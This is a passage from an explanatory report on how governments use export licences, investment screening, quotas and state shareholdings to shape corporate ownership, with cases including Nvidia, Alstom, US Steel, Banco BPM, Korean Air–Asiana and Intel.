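China also decides which foreign customers can buy. Its exports of rare-earth magnets reached a record in the first half of 2026, but Hsiao (2026) found in *China's magnet exports hit record highs* that Beijing was holding back sales to the United States and, since January, to Japan. *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, presents the tighter export controls as a move towards clearer rules. These controls put pressure on other governments but do not require any Chinese company to merge.

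### Nvidia, AMD and the price of an export licence

The United States has tried to trade export permission for money. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling its H20 chip in China. That August it agreed to license sales there of the H20 and the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, in return for 15% of the revenue. Outlook Business' *Nvidia, AMD Reportedly Agree to Pay 15% of China Chip Sales* called this the first known case of American companies sharing revenue in exchange for export approval.

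The arrangement had an obvious legal problem because the US Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State" (TechTarget). The government could call the payment a fee, but Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told reporters that 15% of sales revenue was about as standard as a tax could be. The Export Control Reform Act also restricts fees for export licences. Scissors did not expect the arrangement to last, according to Fortune (2025).

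Nvidia never paid the 15%. Its general counsel, Timothy Teter, told congressional investigators under oath in December 2026 that he had refused because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*). Nvidia had in any case shipped only a few of the chips.

A second arrangement replaced it in December 2025, when the government let Nvidia sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the sale price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that President Donald Trump first asked for 50%, that Huang suggested 15%, and that Huang accepted when Trump decided on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reported that Huang described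 the payment as a licensing fee for inspecting the technology. The government may lawfully charge what it costs to issue permits, but a quarter of the sale price is hard to explain as the cost of an inspection.

By November 2026 the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 580,000 H200s. Few reached China at first, partly because Beijing blocked them and then let in only small quantities. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). A 25% share of those sales would be $600 million, but it is unclear how much the government has collected. Washington has since tightened its controls, including on data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

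In both arrangements the government wanted revenue and did not ask Nvidia or AMD to merge with anyone. If it had, the ban on export taxes would probably not have applied, because a merger is not a tax. But officials would still have had to explain how the merger related to the security reasons for controlling the chips.

### When there is only one lawful route to market

Nvidia could have refused the 15% and survived. Outlook Business put China at 13% of its revenue, so without a licence it would still have had customers for most of what it sold. Huang valued the lost Chinese market at about $100 billion a year, which gave him good reason to bargain. A Chinese smelter, however, needed a quota to produce anything, so without one it had no lawful sales at home or abroad.

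The US government also controlled only the export side of the chip trade, so its licences lost much of their value whenever the Chinese government kept the chips out. In rare earths, by contrast, the Chinese state claimed the ore, issued the quotas and owned the groups that gained when a small company lost its quota.

With quotas, as with Parliament's power over the railways in 1921, the ministries did not need reluctant owners to do anything. A company that ignored the call to merge received no quota the following year. The owners who held out longest were those who could sell without a quota, which was possible only where local officials tolerated it.

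## Investment screening: Alstom, US Steel and Banco BPM

A Chinese smelter that lost its quota usually had to close or sell to a state-owned group. Governments that screen takeovers have less power over the target, which keeps its business whether or not the deal goes ahead. But they can still change who owns the company, because a keen buyer may agree to restructure the deal, and if it gives up, another buyer may take its place.

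### The American committee and Italy's golden power

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies, chaired by the Treasury secretary, that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. It has 45 days for a first review and usually another 45 for an investigation. It can clear a deal, negotiate conditions that reduce a security risk, or send the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide.

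US law lets the president suspend or prohibit a purchase that "threatens to impair the national security". The president must first find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might act in a way that threatens security, and find that other laws do not give the president adequate power to deal with the threat. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* sets out both findings. Courts cannot review these findings, although companies can challenge the procedure. If a deal has already closed, the president can order the buyer to sell.

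CFIUS has no power over a merger between two American-owned companies, but Italy's "golden power", which dates from a 2012 law, applies in several industries, including banking, even when the buyer is Italian. It covers defence, energy, transport, communications and other strategic industries, and since 2020 it has also covered banks and insurers. The government can veto a deal or attach conditions if the deal threatens serious harm to public interests, such as security, that existing rules do not protect. If a company disobeys, the government can fine it up to twice the value of the deal.

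### General Electric's two offers for Alstom

The French company Alstom made trains and power-station equipment, including the steam turbines in France's nuclear plants. In April 2014 the American company General Electric (GE) offered €12.35 billion in cash for Alstom's energy business, which brought in about 70% of Alstom's sales. Alstom would have kept only its train business. Its chief executive had negotiated without telling the government, and the economy minister, Arnaud Montebourg, publicly encouraged Siemens of Germany to make a rival offer.

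French law already required foreign buyers to get the minister's permission for purchases in defence and a few other fields. On 14 May, two weeks after GE announced its offer, the government issued a decree that added energy, water, transport, communications and public health. The minister could now refuse GE's purchase or set conditions on it to protect public order, public security or national defence. If GE went ahead without permission, the purchase would be void.

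When GE made its offer, the rules did not require permission for most of what it was buying. Compared with those rules, the decree was a threat, because it let the government block a purchase that GE had been free to make.

On 16 June Siemens and Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy Industries made a joint offer for parts of Alstom's energy business. GE changed its own offer three days later.

| Alstom business | GE's offer in April | GE's offer in June |
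|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines and most coal-plant equipment | GE buys it | GE buys it |
| Electricity grid equipment | GE buys it | Joint venture |
| Hydroelectric and offshore wind equipment | GE buys it | Joint venture |
| Nuclear steam turbines | GE buys it | Joint venture, with a veto for the French state |

GE kept the headline price the same. Alstom agreed to reinvest about €2.5 billion of the proceeds in the three joint ventures, which the two companies would own roughly equally. GE also agreed to sell Alstom its rail signalling business and promised to create 1,000 jobs in France.

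The government also obtained an option to buy up to 20% of Alstom from Bouygues, the construction and telecoms group that was Alstom's largest shareholder. In the meantime, Bouygues lent the state the votes attached to those shares. Alstom's board accepted GE's new offer on 21 June, and Montebourg's successor, Emmanuel Macron, authorised the purchase in November.

GE faced other pressures besides the decree. Siemens's rival offer gave it a commercial reason to improve its terms, and France's state-owned railway and electricity companies were important customers of Alstom. But without the decree, GE could probably have won by satisfying only Alstom's shareholders, who had little reason to ask for a state veto over nuclear turbines.

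Most of what the government obtained did not last. The purchase closed in November 2015, and the state let its option to buy shares expire unused in 2017. In 2018 Alstom sold its stakes in the joint ventures to GE for about €2.6 billion. GE created very few of the promised jobs and paid a €50 million penalty. The government had cared most about the nuclear turbine business and had used its screening power to keep a say in it. Ten years later, in 2024, the state-owned electricity company EDF bought much of that business back.

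### Nippon Steel's bid for US Steel

The US government used its screening power on a deal that both companies wanted. In 2023 the American steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs tried to buy US Steel with the support of the United Steelworkers union, but Japan's Nippon Steel offered more, according to S&P Global. That December US Steel agreed to sell itself to Nippon Steel for $55 a share in cash, 40% above its stock price. Including debt, the deal was worth $14.9 billion.

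The union opposed the sale, and both main parties wanted to win Pennsylvania, where US Steel has its headquarters, in the 2024 election. President Joe Biden said the company should stay in American hands, and Donald Trump promised to block the sale. CFIUS received the companies' notice in March 2024 and referred the deal to Biden on 23 December, and he prohibited it on 3 January 2025.

The companies sued, arguing that Biden had decided for political reasons. According to *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025), Nippon Steel also dropped its plan to buy the whole company and proposed to "invest heavily" without taking a majority. In April, President Trump told CFIUS to start a new review of the purchase. On 13 June he allowed the purchase on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement.

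Trump's order repeated Biden's finding that Nippon Steel might take action that threatened national security, but added that conditions could deal with the threat. The official view of the danger was therefore the same in June as in January, but Nippon Steel had become willing to concede more to get the deal approved.

Before the prohibition, Nippon Steel had promised to invest about $2.7 billion in US Steel's unionised mills. The agreement required about $11 billion of new investment in US Steel by 2028. US Steel's chief executive and most of its directors had to be American citizens, and three independent directors had to supervise compliance and report to the government. US Steel also issued a golden share, a special share that gives a government a veto over named company decisions without a majority stake. An AP report in Spotlight PA (2025) says the risk of a permanent block forced Nippon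 Steel to add the golden share and raise its investment. Friedman and colleagues are more cautious about the investment, because it is unclear whether the government asked for the $11 billion or Nippon Steel offered it.

US Steel's shareholders got none of this. They received $55 a share when the deal closed on 18 June 2025, the same price as the 2023 offer, as DW noted.

Nippon Steel could have given up the purchase, but it would then have owed US Steel a $565 million fee. Whether this was coercion depends on what the United States would normally have done. If it would have let a company from an allied country buy a steelmaker on modest conditions, the prohibition was a threat that Trump then used to get better terms. Lincicome (2026) takes this view in *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump’s State Corporatism* and counts the deal among several in which the government threatened companies to gain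 control over them. The government did not compel the merger itself, which both companies had wanted from the start.

The approval can also lapse, because Trump's order still prohibits the purchase unless the companies "remain in compliance" with the agreement. Nippon Steel therefore has to keep its promises after spending billions of dollars on mills it cannot move, when it has much more to lose than during the talks.

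### What the golden share controls

In *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, the technology blog Techdirt, a harsh critic of the arrangement, reproduced the main clause of US Steel's new charter. While Trump is president, US Steel needs written consent from him or someone he names for the decisions below. At other times it needs the consent of the agencies that monitor the agreement.

| Decision that needs consent | Until |
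|---|---|
| Changing the charter | No end date |
| Changing the company's name, leaving Pittsburgh or moving its legal home abroad | No end date |
| Reducing, waiving or delaying the promised investment | No end date |
| Closing, idling or selling the Granite City plant in Illinois | June 2027 |
| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | June 2035 |
| Going against the agencies' recommendations on trade cases | No end date |
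| Making a material acquisition of an American competitor of US Steel or its suppliers | No end date |
| Selling steel for less than 85% of a benchmark price, averaged over six months | No end date |
| Accepting direct financial help from the Japanese government | No end date |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | June 2030 |
| Making major changes to where it gets steel and raw materials in the United States | No end date |

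Exceptions include temporary shutdowns and commercial loans from Japanese state lenders. Friedman and colleagues also list a veto over moving production or jobs out of the country. The share pays no dividends and carries no other votes, but its holder can appoint one independent director.

The veto over acquisitions matters most for mergers. If US Steel wants to buy an American rival, the government can block the purchase without proving in court that it would harm competition, but the charter gives the government no power to make US Steel buy another company.

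CNBC's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) reported that the charter names Trump but no future president, and passes the veto to the Treasury and Commerce departments when he leaves office. Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer who once served on CFIUS, told CNBC that this might be mostly for show, because both departments work for the president. David Plotinsky, who used to lead the Justice Department's reviews of foreign investment, was more troubled, telling S&P Global that it was not normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews.

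### How Washington has used the golden share

When the deal closed, Nippon Steel's chairman, Eiji Hashimoto, said he had "no concern" that Washington would use the vetoes to block the company's plans, according to Asia News Network's *Nippon Steel completes acquisition of U.S. Steel*.

Three months later, in September 2025, US Steel announced that Granite City would stop processing steel slabs, although it would keep paying the roughly 800 workers there. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company that Trump would use the golden share to prevent this. US Steel then said it would keep supplying the plant "indefinitely". According to Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025), the White House described its intervention as a threat to use the veto, so Trump never had to use it formally. US Steel would not discuss the White House's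 account, but it had reversed a decision announced weeks earlier and gave no other explanation. By February 2026, Lincicome wrote, Granite City's old blast furnaces were running again.

This is the only known use of the veto, but Trump has used other rights that come with the share. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation Senior Vice President* (2025), he chose William Kimmitt, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, to exercise the government's powers and appointed David Shapiro, another Commerce official, to US Steel's board.

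In June 2026 US Steel announced that it would invest up to $2.5 billion of the $11 billion in its Mon Valley plants near Pittsburgh (Dufalla, 2026, *U.S. Steel pledges up to $2.5 billion*). The money will pay for a rolling mill to replace one that is 87 years old.

But the golden share does not stop US Steel from moving work to its non-union plants in the United States, one of the union's main fears about the sale. The share might have helped the union indirectly. Labour experts quoted in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) thought the union could bargain for more because the government had already secured some protection for jobs. They also warned that the company might be slower to agree to higher wages when it needed federal consent to change its plans. In November 2026 the union won, through its own negotiations, a commitment of $4.5 billion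 for plants where it represents the workers, according to Inside INdiana Business' *United Steelworkers, U.S. Steel reach agreement on labor contract* (2026).

### Italy's conditions for UniCredit

In November 2024 UniCredit, Italy's second-largest bank, offered about €10 billion in its own shares for a smaller rival, Banco BPM. The government had just sold part of its stake in Monte dei Paschi di Siena, a bank it had rescued in 2017, and Banco BPM was one of the buyers. Ministers hoped the two banks would merge to form a third large Italian bank. UniCredit's bid threatened that plan, and the economy minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, complained that UniCredit had bid without the government's agreement.

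On 18 April 2025 the government used its golden power to approve the purchase on four main conditions:

- UniCredit had to stop doing business in Russia within nine months.
- For five years, neither bank could reduce its lending in Italy relative to its deposits.
- They could not reduce their lending to large projects in Italy.
- For five years, Banco BPM's fund manager, Anima, could not reduce the share of its investments that it held in Italian securities.

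These conditions also covered UniCredit's existing operations. The bank would have had to change its business in Russia and limit how it ran its own Italian branches. It could avoid them by dropping the bid. If it bought Banco BPM and broke a condition, it could be fined up to about €20 billion, twice what it was offering for Banco BPM.

UniCredit challenged the conditions in the regional administrative court in Rome. On 12 July the court struck down the condition on project lending and the five-year term of the condition on loans and deposits. It upheld the conditions on Russia and Anima and accepted that national security can include economic security. This left the government considerable freedom to intervene when one Italian bank tries to take over another.

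The European Commission objected too. It had approved the merger under EU competition law in June, on condition that UniCredit sell 209 branches. EU law lets a national government restrict a merger that the Commission has reviewed only to protect legitimate interests such as public security. On 14 July the Commission told Italy that the Italian government's conditions might break this rule.

UniCredit withdrew the bid anyway on 22 July, the day before it was due to end, and blamed uncertainty about the golden power. That was probably not the whole reason, because Banco BPM's board had opposed the bid and the bank's shares had mostly traded above UniCredit's offer. Even without the conditions, the bid might have failed unless UniCredit paid more. But the conditions made Banco BPM less valuable to UniCredit, which gave it less reason to raise its offer.

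In November 2025 the Commission began formal proceedings against Italy over its use of the golden power in banking. Even if Italy loses, that will not revive UniCredit's bid. A government can therefore defeat a deal through unlawful screening if the buyer gives up before the courts or the Commission finish.

### Who gained from UniCredit's withdrawal

Banco BPM stayed independent, but the merger with Monte dei Paschi that the government had hoped for did not happen. Monte dei Paschi had already bid for the investment bank Mediobanca in January 2025. Ministers welcomed that bid, and by September Monte dei Paschi had won more than 80% of Mediobanca's shares.

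The French bank Crédit Agricole, which already owned a bank in Italy, also benefited. It held 9.9% of Banco BPM before UniCredit's bid, bought more shares during and after the contest, and by early 2026 was the largest shareholder with a little over 20%. After the government put heavy conditions on an Italian buyer, a foreign bank was best placed to take over Banco BPM.

### How often governments get the owner they want

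Famous cases like these may be a poor guide to how screening usually works. The best wider evidence comes from Dinc and Erel's study of European takeover attempts, which compared how governments treated foreign and domestic buyers. They collected the governments' reactions by hand, so they could include informal opposition and support as well as formal vetoes.

Dinc and Erel found that governments resisted foreign buyers and supported domestic ones. In the published version of their paper, they found that governments were more nationalist in countries and periods with strong far-right parties, and when the government itself was weak. In their 2009 working paper, they judged intervention very effective at both stopping foreign buyers and helping domestic ones succeed.

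This success rate probably overstates governments' influence somewhat, because ministers choose which bids to oppose and may avoid fights they expect to lose. The data also capture support for a domestic buyer mainly when one exists, so the study can show that a government's help raised that buyer's chances, but not how often a government wanted a domestic buyer and found none.

Screening can also deter potential buyers from ever making a bid. After Congress strengthened CFIUS in 2007, foreign takeovers of American companies in the affected industries fell by 68% relative to other companies. The affected companies also lost between 1% and 2% of their market value around the main steps in passing the law, because investors expected fewer bids. A company's owners can therefore lose money because of screening even if the government never blocks a bid.

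### Why blocking one buyer may not produce another

Blocking a foreign buyer helps a domestic one by lowering the price it has to beat. Suppose a foreign company would pay $55 a share for a target, a domestic company would pay at most $45, and the owners would sell for anything above $40. In an open contest, the foreign company wins by offering slightly more than $45. If the government blocks it, the domestic company can buy the target for a little over $40. But if the owners won't sell for less than $50, blocking the foreign company leaves the target independent, because the domestic company won't pay that much.

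Something similar happened to US Steel. In January 2025, days after Biden's prohibition, news reports said that Cleveland-Cliffs was planning a new bid with another American steelmaker, Nucor, in the high $30s a share. That was roughly what US Steel's shares had been worth before the Nippon Steel deal, since Nippon Steel's $55 offer had been 40% above the market price of about $39. US Steel chose to keep fighting for Nippon Steel's offer.

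No French company able to buy Alstom's energy business came forward, so the French government bargained with foreign companies and took an option to buy shares itself. The Italian government had domestic banks to choose from, but it could not make Banco BPM and Monte dei Paschi want to merge.

Spain had a similar experience after it backed Gas Natural's bid for the electricity company Endesa and put conditions on a higher offer from E.ON of Germany. E.ON eventually gave up, but Gas Natural had already withdrawn by then. Endesa still came under foreign control when the Italian energy company Enel took it over, at first with a Spanish partner.

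A government that insists on a domestic buyer therefore needs a second lever to make buying worthwhile. It can use public money to lower the buyer's cost, as South Korea did when a state-owned bank helped finance Korean Air's purchase of its rival Asiana.

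## State shareholdings: Korean Air and Asiana, and Washington's stake in Intel

In December 2020 the state-owned Korea Development Bank (KDB) bought 10.7% of Hanjin KAL, Korean Air's parent company, so that Korean Air could take over its smaller rival Asiana. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. The stakes were almost the same size, but only the Korean one led to a merger. KDB tied its investment to the takeover and kept a say in how Hanjin KAL carried it out. The US government did not require a merger in return for its investment, and it promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

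### How KDB paid for the takeover

Asiana was deep in debt when the pandemic cut its passenger numbers in 2020. HDC Hyundai Development had agreed to buy it for 2.5 trillion won but cancelled the deal. KDB, Asiana's main creditor, then contacted many other possible buyers, including Hanjin KAL, according to Inquirer's *Korean flag carriers eye tie-up as policy lender backs $1.62 billion deal*. By the end of September, Asiana's losses had used up half its share capital. Yu reported in *Korean Air and Asiana Airlines Reduce Risks* that the rest would be gone by year-end without new money, and that lenders might then demand early repayment.

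On 16 November KDB announced that it would put 800 billion won (about $720 million) into Hanjin KAL, with 500 billion won going to new shares and 300 billion won to bonds exchangeable for Korean Air shares. Hanjin KAL lent the money to Korean Air, which passed 600 billion won to Asiana by the end of the year. Korean Air then raised 3.3 trillion won by selling new shares, and eventually paid 1.5 trillion won for 63.88% of Asiana and 300 billion won for Asiana bonds. According to Jo's *Industrial Bank Invests 800 Billion KRW in Hanjin KAL*, KDB argued that this structure kept the public cost down because other investors would supply much of the money.

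For Hanjin KAL, this was mainly an offer. KDB had some power to threaten, since it was the largest creditor of both airlines and, with another state bank, had lent them 2.9 trillion won that year (Jo, in *Investment in Hanjin Kal is Not to Protect Current Affiliate's Management Rights*). But there is no sign that it threatened Korean Air's credit, and Hanjin KAL's chairman, Cho Won-tae, had his own reason to want the money.

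### The fight for control of Hanjin KAL

Cho was in danger of losing the company. An activist fund, KCGI, and its allies, including Cho's elder sister, held 46.7% of Hanjin KAL. Cho and his presumed allies, among them Delta Air Lines, held 41.1%. KDB's new shares reduced the rivals' stake to about 42% and that of Cho's side to about 37%. If KDB voted with Cho, his side would have about 47%, more than the rivals.

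KCGI asked a court to stop the share sale. It said the government was using taxpayers' money "to defend Cho Won-tae's control over the group", according to Daum's *KDB says Hanjin KAL funding on the up and up*. KDB promised to stay neutral. It said it needed shares because a lender could not supervise the merger, and that selling shares to all existing shareholders instead would take at least two months.

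On 1 December the court allowed the sale. It found that Hanjin KAL needed the money to buy Asiana and that management could choose this way of raising it. KDB's chairman, Lee Dong-gull, said of the dispute, "We could not wait until their fight was over" (Nam and Kang, 2020, *Seoul court clears way for Korean Air’s $1.6 bn Asiana deal*).

KDB's support for Cho later split the rival alliance, according to KED Global's *Korean activist fund KCIG to sell Hanjin KAL stake to local builder*, and in 2022 KCGI agreed to sell its shares to the Hoban construction group. So KDB only had to win over the managers, not the largest group of shareholders, because the managers could issue new shares and stood to keep their jobs by doing so.

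### What KDB asked for in return

Seongpil Cho, in *Hanjin KAL and KDB Sign Investment Agreement*, describes seven obligations on Hanjin KAL. The main ones were:

- It had to appoint three outside directors chosen by KDB.
- It had to consult KDB on major decisions and, for some, get its consent.
- It had to draw up and carry out a plan to integrate the two airlines.
- It had to set up an ethics committee and let outsiders evaluate Korean Air's management.
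- It had to pledge Korean Air shares to KDB and could not sell them.

Breaking the main terms would cost Hanjin KAL 50 billion won plus damages. That was small compared with the 1.8 trillion won takeover, so the terms binding Cho personally probably mattered more. Cho pledged his own Hanjin KAL shares, worth about 170 billion won, and KDB said he would have to give them up if the company performed badly. Lee also warned that Cho would lose the chairmanship, according to Daum's *KDB pushes heiress out and warns Hanjin chair can be next*.

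KDB made the contract with Hanjin KAL itself, so the obligations would have continued even if KCGI had won control and replaced Cho.

### Four years of competition reviews

KDB could help pay for the takeover, but it could not grant the approvals needed abroad. The deal needed clearance in 14 jurisdictions, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Korean Air Secures Close of $1.3 Billion Acquisition of Asiana Airlines* (2024). South Korea's competition authority gave conditional approval in February 2022, followed by Britain in March 2023 and Japan in January 2024.

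The European Commission demanded the largest concessions. According to Atlas Network's *Commission approves the acquisition of Asiana by Korean Air subject to conditions*, Korean Air had to sell Asiana's worldwide cargo aircraft business and help T'Way, a smaller Korean airline, start flying from Seoul to Barcelona, Paris, Frankfurt and Rome. The US Justice Department also investigated but took no action.

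Asiana's divided board had to agree to the cargo sale. A week before the board first met to vote, KDB's new chairman, Kang Seok-hoon, told parliament he believed it would make "a reasonable decision", according to Asia Economy's *Asiana Board Will Make Rational Decision on Cargo Sale* (2023). One director resigned before that meeting. KED Global (2023) reported that on 2 November 2023 three of the remaining five directors voted for the sale, one voted against and one cast a blank ballot. Korean Air then said that a funding agreement between the airlines would ease Asiana's financial difficulties (ch-aviation's *Korea's Asiana secures funding following cargo sale decision* (2023)).

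Asiana's directors were under more pressure than Hanjin KAL's had been in 2020. They had to give up a profitable business to save the merger, and Asiana still needed cash from the buyer and patience from its main creditor, which wanted the merger. As with Chrysler, though, the alternative was probably worse. South Korea's top financial regulator had told parliament in 2020 that nobody else was willing to take Asiana on.

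Korean Air completed its purchase of Asiana on 12 December 2024 and ran it as a subsidiary while preparing a full merger. In August 2026, 99.3% of the votes at an Asiana shareholder meeting favoured the merger (Lee, 2026, *Korean Air-Asiana merger enters final phase*). The result is weak evidence of what independent shareholders wanted, because Korean Air held more than three-quarters of the votes present. The airlines plan to combine on 17 December 2026 under Asiana's chief executive, Song Bo-young (Kang, 2026, *Asiana CEO tapped to lead integrated Korean Air*). South Korea will then have only one full-service airline.

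Hanjin KAL has repaid the bonds, but KDB still has influence over it as a shareholder. In July 2026 KDB held 10.58% of the shares, while Cho's family and associates held 20.57% and Hoban held 20.15%. An analyst quoted in Park (2026), *Ho-Ban Expands Stake in HANJINKAL to 20.15%*, expected KDB to start preparing a sale in 2027. The buyer of KDB's shares could decide who controls the airline.

### The approach to TSMC

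The US government considered a combination involving Intel before it bought shares in the company. Intel designs chips and also has a foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. It had fallen behind Taiwan's TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker.

Most public information about this approach comes from unnamed sources. On 14 February 2025 Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Weighs Operating US Intel Factories After Trump Request* (2025) reported that US officials had suggested TSMC take a controlling stake in Intel's factories, and its source said TSMC was receptive. But Reuters' *Trump may not support foreign firm operating Intel's US factories* (2025) reported that a White House official soon said the administration was "unlikely" to support a foreign company running the factories.

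In March, Reuters' *TSMC pitched Intel foundry JV to Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom* reported a different plan, citing four sources. TSMC would run Intel's factories through a joint venture but own no more than half of it, and American chip designers would take stakes. By April TSMC's proposed share was down to 20%, according to Reuters' *Intel, TSMC recently discussed chipmaking joint venture, the Information reports*, which also relayed a claim that officials were pressing both companies to make a deal. Later that month TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that the company was not discussing a joint venture with anyone.

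According to all these reports, officials asked TSMC to help Intel. None describes a specific threat, and nobody involved has fully explained why the idea failed. TSMC had little commercial reason to rescue a competitor. It had plenty of customers and did not need American loans. President Trump had threatened tariffs on imported chips, but TSMC could respond by building more of its own factories in the United States, and in March it promised to invest another $100 billion there.

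The plan also met opposition in the United States, where four former Intel directors argued against it in Fortune (Yoffie, Hundt and colleagues, 2025, *Trump wants TSMC to take over Intel’s plants. That’s a terrible idea*). The White House's own doubts about a foreign operator probably hurt the plan's chances too, since TSMC might have negotiated a deal only to see the president reject it.

### Shares in exchange for grants

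On 7 August 2025 Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Two weeks later Intel agreed to sell the government 433.3 million shares for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 each, below the market price.

The government paid for its stake with money it had already awarded to Intel. According to Intel (2025), $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking. The other $3.2 billion came from its award under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Intel receives that part only as it meets the programme's conditions, and the matching shares stay in escrow until then.

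Intel did get better terms for its grants. When the deal closed on 27 August, Intel received the $5.7 billion at once, and the government dropped the project milestones the company had needed to meet. The government also gave up its right to a share of the cash from especially successful projects, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025).

### Why the terms discourage a break-up

Under the original agreement, as set out in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information. It must vote for the directors and proposals that the board recommends and against any that the board does not. It can vote freely only if a proposal would breach the agreement, make it harder for Intel to comply, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government.

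The stake therefore strengthens Intel's board. If the directors wanted a merger, they could normally count on the government's 9.9%, about a fifth of the majority they would need. Shareholders who wanted to replace the directors and sell the factories would start with that 9.9% against them if they tried to take control, as KCGI did at Hanjin KAL.

The government also received five-year warrants, which let it buy another 240.5 million shares, about 5% of the company, at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%.

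If Intel sold most of that business while its shares were trading at $25, the government could buy 240.5 million shares at $5 a share below the market price, which would cost the other shareholders about $1.2 billion. The penalty grows as Intel's share price rises. In July 2026 the government's stake was worth $42 billion (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*), or about $97 a share. At that price the penalty would be about $18.5 billion, ignoring any effect of the new shares on the price.

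A joint venture like the one TSMC reportedly proposed in March 2025 would trigger the warrants if it left Intel with less than 51% of the foundry business. The government went from exploring such a deal to penalising it within six months. Intel can still sell up to 49% of the business, but it warned investors that the government's stake might make other companies less willing to do major deals with it.

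### Forty companies, by one count

The Intel deal was the largest of many. In November 2026, *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reported that the government had stakes in 40 companies, based on a tally by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Three months earlier, *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (Lincicome, 2026) had given Cato's count as 31 deals. Another think tank, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), keeps its own tracker, *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*.

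| Source | Date | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | Mid-2026 | 29 deals | $26.5 billion |
| Roytburg | July 2026 | 30 deals | $26.7 billion |
| Lincicome, from Cato | August 2026 | 31 deals | Not given |
| Klaassen, from Cato | November 2026 | 40 companies | Not given |

Some of the difference is growth, but the trackers also count different things. CFR includes "quasi-equity", which gives the government some of the benefits of ownership without ordinary shares. Roytburg notes that some deals are signed contracts, while others, including nine with quantum computing companies, are closer to outlines of terms. Counting only signed contracts gives a lower total.

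There is also no official list to check. The stakes are spread across at least four agencies, and the private companies involved do not have to file public accounts. Roytburg's counts by agency add up to 32 for 30 deals, presumably because two agencies shared some of them.

### What the government has used its stakes for

The US government is not known to have used any of these stakes to push a merger. Its clearest intervention was at US Steel, where a golden share helped it stop the company from winding down work at a plant. It has mainly tried to find customers for Intel. Lincicome cites reports that when Apple's chief executive was at the White House asking for a tariff exemption, Trump and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, pressed him to have Intel make Apple's chips. Apple got the exemption, and in June 2026 Trump announced a deal between the two companies, which they had not confirmed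 by August. Nvidia and SpaceX also agreed to work with Intel, reportedly under similar pressure.

The government's leverage over Apple came from the tariff, so it did not need Intel shares to apply pressure. But the shares gave it a financial reason to help Intel, and a government with that reason might one day favour a merger that would raise the value of its stake.

The best argument for these stakes is that some companies matter to national security but cannot compete without public money. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that factories in Taiwan make over 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and that Intel is the only US-based company that can make them. It adds that public investment can attract private money and, unlike a grant, lets taxpayers share in any profit.

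Most of the profit so far has come from Intel. Lincicome found that the other investments had returned little by August 2026, and that Intel's shares had fallen almost 40% since June. The gain also remains unrealized until the government sells.

His more serious objection is that the government appears to have coerced some companies into these deals, or at least made a permit or subsidy depend on them. Intel's filing supports this for subsidies, describing the shares as compensation for the payments and "a condition to the [Department of Commerce's] willingness to permit" them. Asking for shares in return for a subsidy is an offer if the company has no prior claim to the money. But Intel already had a signed grant agreement and had spent at least $7.9 billion on the projects it covered, so the demand was a threat to withhold any money it would otherwise have received.

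## How coercive each lever proved

Most companies under pressure had some freedom to refuse, but it was limited. Intel could have turned the US government down in 2025, though not without consequences. Britain's railways had no choice about merging in 1921. The table lists the most coercive levers first.

| Lever | Case | Cost of refusal | Outside option | Legal force | Result | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
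| Statute | British railways, 1921 | A tribunal sets the terms | None | Full | Four merged companies | 25 years, until nationalisation |
| Statute | Lakshmi Vilas Bank, 2020 | Owners had no way to refuse | None | Full | Merged in ten days | Yes, but investors are still suing |
| Statute with a court test | British coal, 1930 | None until a court approved | Wait | Conditional | No compulsory merger by mid-1933 | – |
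| Emergency ordinance | Credit Suisse, 2023 | Bankruptcy or state-led restructuring | None | Shareholders lost their vote, boards did not | Merged with UBS | Yes, but the bond write-off is in dispute |
| Last-resort loan | Chrysler, 2009 | Liquidation | None | None | Fiat took over management | Yes |
| Credit withdrawal | LG Semicon, 1999 | No new loans, perhaps recall of old ones | Few other lenders | None over the merger | Sold to Hyundai | Yes, after a debt crisis |
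| Production quotas | Chinese rare earths, 2010s | Loss of all lawful business | Illegal production | Full over quotas | Six groups held nearly all quotas | Yes, in even fewer groups |
| Procurement | Western Air Express, 1930 | Losing a major route | An older mail contract | Over contracts only | Formed TWA with a rival | Yes, but the contract did not |
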